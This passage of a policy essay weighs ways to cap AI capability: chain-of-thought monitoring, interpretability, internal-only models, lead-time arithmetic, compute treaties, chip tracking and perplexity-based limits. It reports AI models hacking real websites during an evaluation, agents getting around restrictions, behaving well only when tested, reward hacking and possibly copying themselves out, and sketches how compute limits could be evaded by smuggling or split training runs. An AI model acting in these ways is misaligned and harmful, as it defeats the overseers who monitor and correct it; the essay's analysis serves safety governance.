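Outside assessors could make these decisions more credible. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Neither the arrangement nor the pledge gives outsiders the power to keep a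 cap in place.

A second possible condition for lifting the cap is that people can reliably monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on successive limits to AI capability and show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but it has not settled the threshold or what counts as passing.

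Developers currently do much of this monitoring by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. A model that writes down an intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI evaluates how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before release. Anthropic argues in its August risk report that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, because in tests they are poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions, though it acknowledges that it may be wrong. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is probably right for now, but expects the claim to become less true over time.

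If Mowshowitz is right, developers will find this condition harder to meet as their models improve. That strengthens the argument for holding capability steady while researchers improve monitoring, because a monitor that works on today's model may fail on its successor. A hardware cap would help only if operators also offset improvements in software.

Monitoring can also fail for simpler reasons, such as nobody reading the logs. Mowshowitz reports that in one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company did not notice until it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. An operator should confirm that someone has been reviewing the logs before treating a lack of reported incidents as a reason to lift the cap.

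A third candidate is interpretability, which means working out what a network is doing internally. If researchers could read a network's goals from its parameters, they would depend much less on its behaviour during tests, which might change when it detects signs that it is being watched. In its August risk report, Anthropic defines a misaligned computation as one that could influence the model's output and that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to. It adds that this understanding might come from powerful interpretability tools, which may not exist yet. Without them, developers have to judge a model mainly by what it does and writes.

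If lifting the cap required a complete explanation of the model, nobody could say how long the cap would have to last. A more practical rule would require several imperfect methods to agree. This helps only if the methods fail for different reasons. If three methods each miss a dangerous model one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But a model that recognises it is being tested and behaves well may fool several of them at once.

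### Restricted release and internal-only models

Operators can lift some restrictions and keep others, for example by first giving a powerful model to a few vetted users. This limits how many people can direct it and what they can use it for. OpenAI does this with Daybreak, a programme for cyber defence, and Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. 日本時事新聞 reports that only approved defenders and researchers can use the strongest abilities that each offers.

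Vetted access suits the problem that the HAWK result raised, because defenders can find and repair weaknesses first if they get the model before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic warns that developers need to decide what to do if a model discovers a flaw that immediately affects systems in use. Vetted access gives defenders time, but it does not make it faster to replace a broken cipher on millions of devices, and it relies on approved users to protect their accounts.

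A stricter option is to keep a model inside the company. Anthropic's August risk report describes a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that the company intends only for internal use. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be specialised for internal tasks, that Anthropic may consider it too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may fear it would speed up competitors.

Anthropic argues in the same report that it would detect and limit a model that copied itself out of the company or kept running inside it without permission. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and he thinks it would be quite bad if Model 2 did.

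Keeping a model internal does not stop it from doing harm outside the company. 日本時事新聞 reports that the July attack on Hugging Face mainly involved an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Internal-only use removes the risk of customer misuse, but it does not limit the model's chips, its speed or how many copies staff can run. Employees may also give the model access to source code and internal systems that no customer could reach. If the main worry is the model's own behaviour, internal use may therefore be more dangerous than release.

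An AI company that cannot sell a model can also use it to build the next one. On Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. If a company withheld such a model from the public but used it to develop successors, the software feedback loop would continue.

A company that wanted the benefits of Rogers's plan would have to cap internal use as well. It could reserve most of the model's running time for safeguards and allow only a small, fixed amount for work that makes AI more capable. It would then have to decide which work belongs in each category. A tool that finds errors in training code, for example, could make the next model both easier to inspect and faster to build.

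## Rival projects and limits that bind every developer

A company that caps its own models can't cap anyone else's. Brian Atkins raised this objection with Rogers on the day of the proposal, writing that no "Turing Police" would contain everyone else's AIs. (The phrase comes from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, in which a police force stops AIs from growing too powerful.) If Atkins was right, a careful developer could cap its own AI perfectly for years and someone else would still build an uncapped one.

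### Rogers on the arms race

Rogers worried about governments as well as hackers. He wrote that scientists have a very poor record of getting a technology used as they intend rather than as people with money and power intend. The next day, J. R. Molloy pointed out that an arms race between governments, which Rogers thought plausible, would give everyone a motive to speed up and so undermine Rogers's assumption that AI would improve slowly.

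In April 2004, Rogers took the argument further in a message to another mailing list, SL4. He compared AI to money, which has no value until somebody uses it. A stronger AI is worth more, but the more its owner uses it, the more likely a competitor is to build one. Rogers thought AI would be cheap to build for an advanced technology, and fairly easy to steal.

That leaves the owner with two strategies. The owner can keep the AI secret and restrained, but other people will eventually build their own, and a more aggressive project will overtake it. Or the owner can make the AI grow so fast that nobody can catch up, but then it soon becomes too strong to control. Rogers expected the owner to lose control fairly soon either way, with almost the same average outcome. He still believed that AI was, in theory, somewhat more controllable than others on the list thought. But capping an AI's resources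 is a way of restraining it, so his 2004 argument counts against his 2000 proposal.

Rogers was wrong about the cost of building the strongest models. Only a handful of companies can afford to train them, so a limit would need agreement from far fewer people than Atkins imagined. Rogers was closer to the truth about how easily AI spreads. Copying a model costs almost nothing, even if training it was very expensive, and once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run it.

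The Singularity Institute's controlled ascent had the same weakness. In 2001 the Institute advised that any slowdown be short relative to the time separating one project from the next. It also recognized that waiting helps newcomers, because growing computing power makes AI easier to build.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leading project is L months ahead of its nearest rival and slows to a fraction f of the rival's speed. After t months the rival has made t months of progress. The leader, counting its head start, has made L + ft. The rival draws level when these are equal:

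t = L ÷ (1 − f)

At half speed, a three-month lead therefore lasts six months.

The best closed models are roughly three months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lead from benchmark scores by comparing China's Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

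The leading laboratories are so close that it is hard to tell which is ahead. In Mowshowitz's November 2026 posts on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, but Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, admitted that month that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK. All these comparisons use public models, and the companies have stronger ones they have not released. The one-month lead in the table is an illustration of a close race.

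| Lead | If the leader stops | At half speed | At 90 per cent of rivals' speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months | 65 months |

The leader gets no more extra time in the right-hand column, although the figures look encouraging. A project that runs at 90 per cent speed for 30 months makes 27 months of normal progress, so it ends up three months behind its own schedule, just as it would if it had stopped for three months. Whatever speed the leader chooses, its total delay is always L by the time the rival draws level. A lone developer with a three-month lead can therefore give its safety researchers only three extra months before it loses the lead, though it can choose how to spread them out.

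A leading developer that slows down gets more time if its rivals slow down too, even if they slow down less. If it leads by L months and runs at a fraction f of normal speed while its rivals run at a fraction g, they catch up after L ÷ (g − f) months. With a three-month lead, the leader at half speed and the rivals at 60 per cent, that takes 30 months. This gives the leader 15 months of delay, compared with three if the rivals keep to full speed. If the rivals also run at half speed, they never catch up.

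The formula assumes that rivals progress independently of the leader. In practice they copy published methods, and some may steal unpublished ones. A rival that depends on copying will slow down when the leader does, so the lead may last longer than the formula suggests. But a leader that uses its best model for AI research gives up that help when it caps the model, and a rival that keeps using its own may speed up.

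### What one company has given up

Developers who favour a slowdown want others to join them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little about the dangers from them. But he argued that even one or two extra years of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

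That is four to eight times as long as a three-month lead, so Amodei's plan depends on other people for most of the delay. Anthropic committed to taking the first step alone, by giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The second step is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles. The third step is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify it.

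In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. Amodei still rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely.

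Anthropic also announced that it will voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future AI more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the driver has to stop, but Anthropic has offered to slow to 85. He optimistically assumes that there will be six more generations of models between the start of self-improvement and the most dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days,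 while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

Both totals are upper limits, since Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, but they still fit the lead-time model well. Acting alone, Anthropic has offered about as much delay as a three-month lead allows, and its chief executive asks for four to six times as much once the law applies to his competitors. Häggström may be right that the voluntary wait is far too short for safety, but a company could not make it much longer without falling behind.

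### Caps on everyone's compute

Some proposals would apply the cap to every developer. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one.

Aguirre's running limit is loose by the standards of the 2000 discussion. It corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, which could do the work of 100,000 people by Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power. His caps could therefore prevent the very largest systems, but they would not keep AI below human scale.

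MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, wants much tighter limits. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a registered facility open to monitoring. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the proposed limit.

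This reverses the Institute's earlier position. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. The Institute therefore concentrated on building a benevolent AI. They also warned of an arms race in which the winner might be whoever was most willing to trade safety for speed. That incentive remains, so a treaty has to make cheating difficult as well as illegal.

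### Checking chips and data centres

Inspectors can track chips much more easily than ideas. Few companies can manufacture advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it to a registered data centre and check later that it was still there. Large data centres also need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide. To check what the chips are doing, inspectors could read logs on site or use hardware of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, which stops working unless a regulator keeps issuing tokens.

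The difficulty depends on the limit. The table assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws 700 watts. Real training runs use the chips less efficiently, so they might take two or three times as long.

| H100s | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's limit) | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | 2,000 years |
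| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 2.8 hours | 116 days |

A cheat would need a data centre that uses as much power as a town to break Aguirre's training limit within a few months. Breaking MIRI's would take only a thousand chips, which use no more power than a large office building. Inspectors could enforce Aguirre's looser limit largely from outside, but they would have to know where nearly every chip is to enforce MIRI's.

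Smuggling is therefore a much bigger problem for MIRI's limit. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Huang told a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips. If a thousand chips went missing from a shipment, their new owner could break the limit in under two weeks. The authorities would have to find the chips before then, or make chips that stop working when they leave their registered site.

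A developer might also split a training run among many small clusters, each below the threshold for registration. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips, for example, would have 1,008 chips in total. The clusters would have to exchange updates over the internet, which slows training, but researchers have found ways to do this less often. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on machines in several countries, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 6 per cent of MIRI's limit. A rule about clusters therefore has to treat machines that work together as one cluster, and inspectors have to be able to detect when machines are working together.

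Better algorithms weaken every fixed threshold. If training efficiency triples each year, after two years 10²⁴ FLOP will do what used to take nine times as much. To compensate, the treaty's members would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which 16 unregistered chips could reach in 80 days. At the fastest estimate, a tenfold gain each year, they would have to lower it to 10²² FLOP, which the same chips could reach in a week. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by also restricting research on better algorithms. But enforcing that means watching what people study and publish, which is far more intrusive than counting chips and much easier to evade.

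A limit on training also cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token. At full arithmetic speed, 16 H100s could produce 80,000 tokens a second, enough for 800 agents writing 100 tokens a second each. Memory limits would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot, but an owner who never registered anything could still run a sizeable team of agents.

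The treaty also needs the countries with advanced AI to join. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. It would let the two governments warn each other after something has gone wrong, but it wouldn't let either of them count the other's chips.

### Limiting ability instead of hardware

Compute is a poor guide to ability when software keeps improving, so OpenAI has proposed limiting ability more directly. The company had already asked, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), whether the whole field should slow down as it approached self-improving systems. It suggested that the leading laboratories share ways to reduce the pressure to race.

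A year later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to have safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman also argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is far beyond their understanding.

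This resembles Rogers's proposal, except that it caps ability instead of resources and binds every leading developer. Such commitments need a measure that works for all developers' models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text.

To calculate it, a tester takes text the model has not seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all N tokens:

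loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2. For comparison, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

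Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, but in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he predicts further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 and says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current ways of checking a model's alignment to work less well there. He mentions a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of what developers might have to achieve before they go past a limit.

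Pachocki acknowledges that publishing these numbers shows competitors where OpenAI stands, and says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs that concern. Under a common limit, every developer would have to reveal at least that much to somebody.

### Problems with the yardstick

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their figures for loss per token hard to compare. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 150. If one company divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 1 and 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit.

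Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also have to agree on the test text. Mowshowitz notes that training data and methods affect the scores too, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of unseen text.

A more serious problem is that perplexity misses gains made after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, but OpenAI had made nearly all its progress in later training and in models that reason before they answer. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

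Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he thinks a limit based on loss alone could stop the wrong model. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so it would reach a limit first. Yet o3 scores higher on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

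Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. With benchmarks, the usual problem is the reverse: developers are tempted to make their models look better than they are.

His third objection is that shifting effort into reinforcement learning might make AI less safe, because he thinks that stage carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. An AI that earns rewards by exploiting a mistake in a task may learn to look for mistakes elsewhere.

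The objection is plausible, though Anthropic has its own reasons to dislike the measure, because the usual calculation would make its models look closer to a limit. Even if the objection is right, a perplexity limit might still slow developers down. Ivanov estimates that, for open-weight models, capability at a fixed perplexity still rises about half as fast as at the frontier. If a leader with a three-month lead adopted the limit alone and slowed to the same extent, its rivals would catch up in a little over six months. If everyone adopted it, two years of progress would take nearly four years.

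Larsen and colleagues reach a similar judgement about a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down. They note that Pachocki himself listed several difficulties: comparing laboratories, connecting perplexity to tests that people can act on, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low perplexity can go.

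Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures, along with a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to what people fear than loss is, but they are harder to measure and easier to dispute.

Lorica similarly plans to watch how much of the work on new models AI does and whether developers are getting better at monitoring it. He thinks both deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

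Limits on ability are also harder to check than limits on chips. An inspector can count chips from a factory's records and estimate a data centre's power from outside. To measure a model's loss or its ability to evade monitoring, an assessor needs the model itself, and must also be sure that the company isn't hiding a stronger one. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such evaluators could catch a company that trained a model to look weak. But they can work only where a company or its government lets them in, so they couldn't check a developer in a country that refuses.

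### Laws under discussion in the United States

No US law yet sets such a limit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the news site Transformer, compares the three main proposals in Congress as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would leave internal use largely to the company.

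The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cap on every developer. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable if their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months. If efficiency tripled every year, a given amount of compute would do about five times as much by then, before counting any new chips. Because the bill would limit growth, it need not set a fixed FLOP threshold, which better software would soon make outdated. The regulator would still need a reliable way to measure growth, so the dispute between Pachocki and Kaplan would become a legal question.

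An American law could bind the companies that lead, but not a foreign developer a few months behind them. If American companies ran at half speed and a Chinese rival three months behind continued at full speed, the rival would catch up in six months. It is much less certain that the rival could then maintain that speed without American models to learn from. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China and, in the meantime, to keep its controls on chip exports, which would slow Chinese developers whether or not China agrees.

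### Limiting what an AI can reach

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that all these limits on ability target the wrong thing. Luuk distinguishes intelligence from knowledge and from control, meaning the actions an AI can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. Control is the only one of the three needed for every route to harm. An AI needs all three to invent a new weapon, but only knowledge and control to follow a known recipe, and one that already runs a power grid can do great harm with control alone.

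Luuk supports this with a model of research as a search through hypotheses. A share r of the available hypotheses are productive. With probability β the AI picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of a productive choice is

π = β + (1 − β)r

A superintelligent AI with β = 0.9 and an ordinary one with β = 0.1 do almost equally well when most hypotheses are productive. If only one in ten is productive, their chances of finding one are 0.91 and 0.19, so the superintelligent AI succeeds nearly five times as fast. Its advantage never exceeds ninefold (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare productive hypotheses become.

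Luuk then simulated an AI working through a long series of discoveries. When it could test everything at digital speed, the superintelligent version finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. When ten of the steps needed slow authorisation from outside, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. When each test took a hundred times as long, as a laboratory experiment might, even an AI that always chose the best hypothesis took almost a hundred times as long to finish.

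These results depend heavily on the model's definition of intelligence. In the simulation, a more intelligent AI chooses better tests, but it cannot design a faster test or find a way around an authorisation step. OpenAI's agents did get around restrictions in July. Luuk accepts that purely digital routes are an exception, and recommends physical keys and approval by several people for critical actions.

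Luuk also accepts that lower intelligence delays progress in every scenario, but argues that reducing intelligence is a poor means of control. If AI improves very quickly, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence fast enough, and if it improves slowly, operators also have time to restrict what it can reach. The first objection does not apply to Rogers's cap if operators set it before they switch the AI on. Bostrom's point, which Luuk repeats, still applies: a heavily stunted AI leaves some other system to start the intelligence explosion.

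Luuk's model leaves out competition between developers, although his recommendations may work better under competition than a voluntary cap does. If a bank requires two people to approve large transfers, or a laboratory checks every order for synthetic DNA, the rule applies to every AI, whether or not its developer has agreed to a cap. These defences don't slow a rival's research. They also have to hold against the strongest uncapped AI in the world, which a careful developer doesn't weaken by capping its own.
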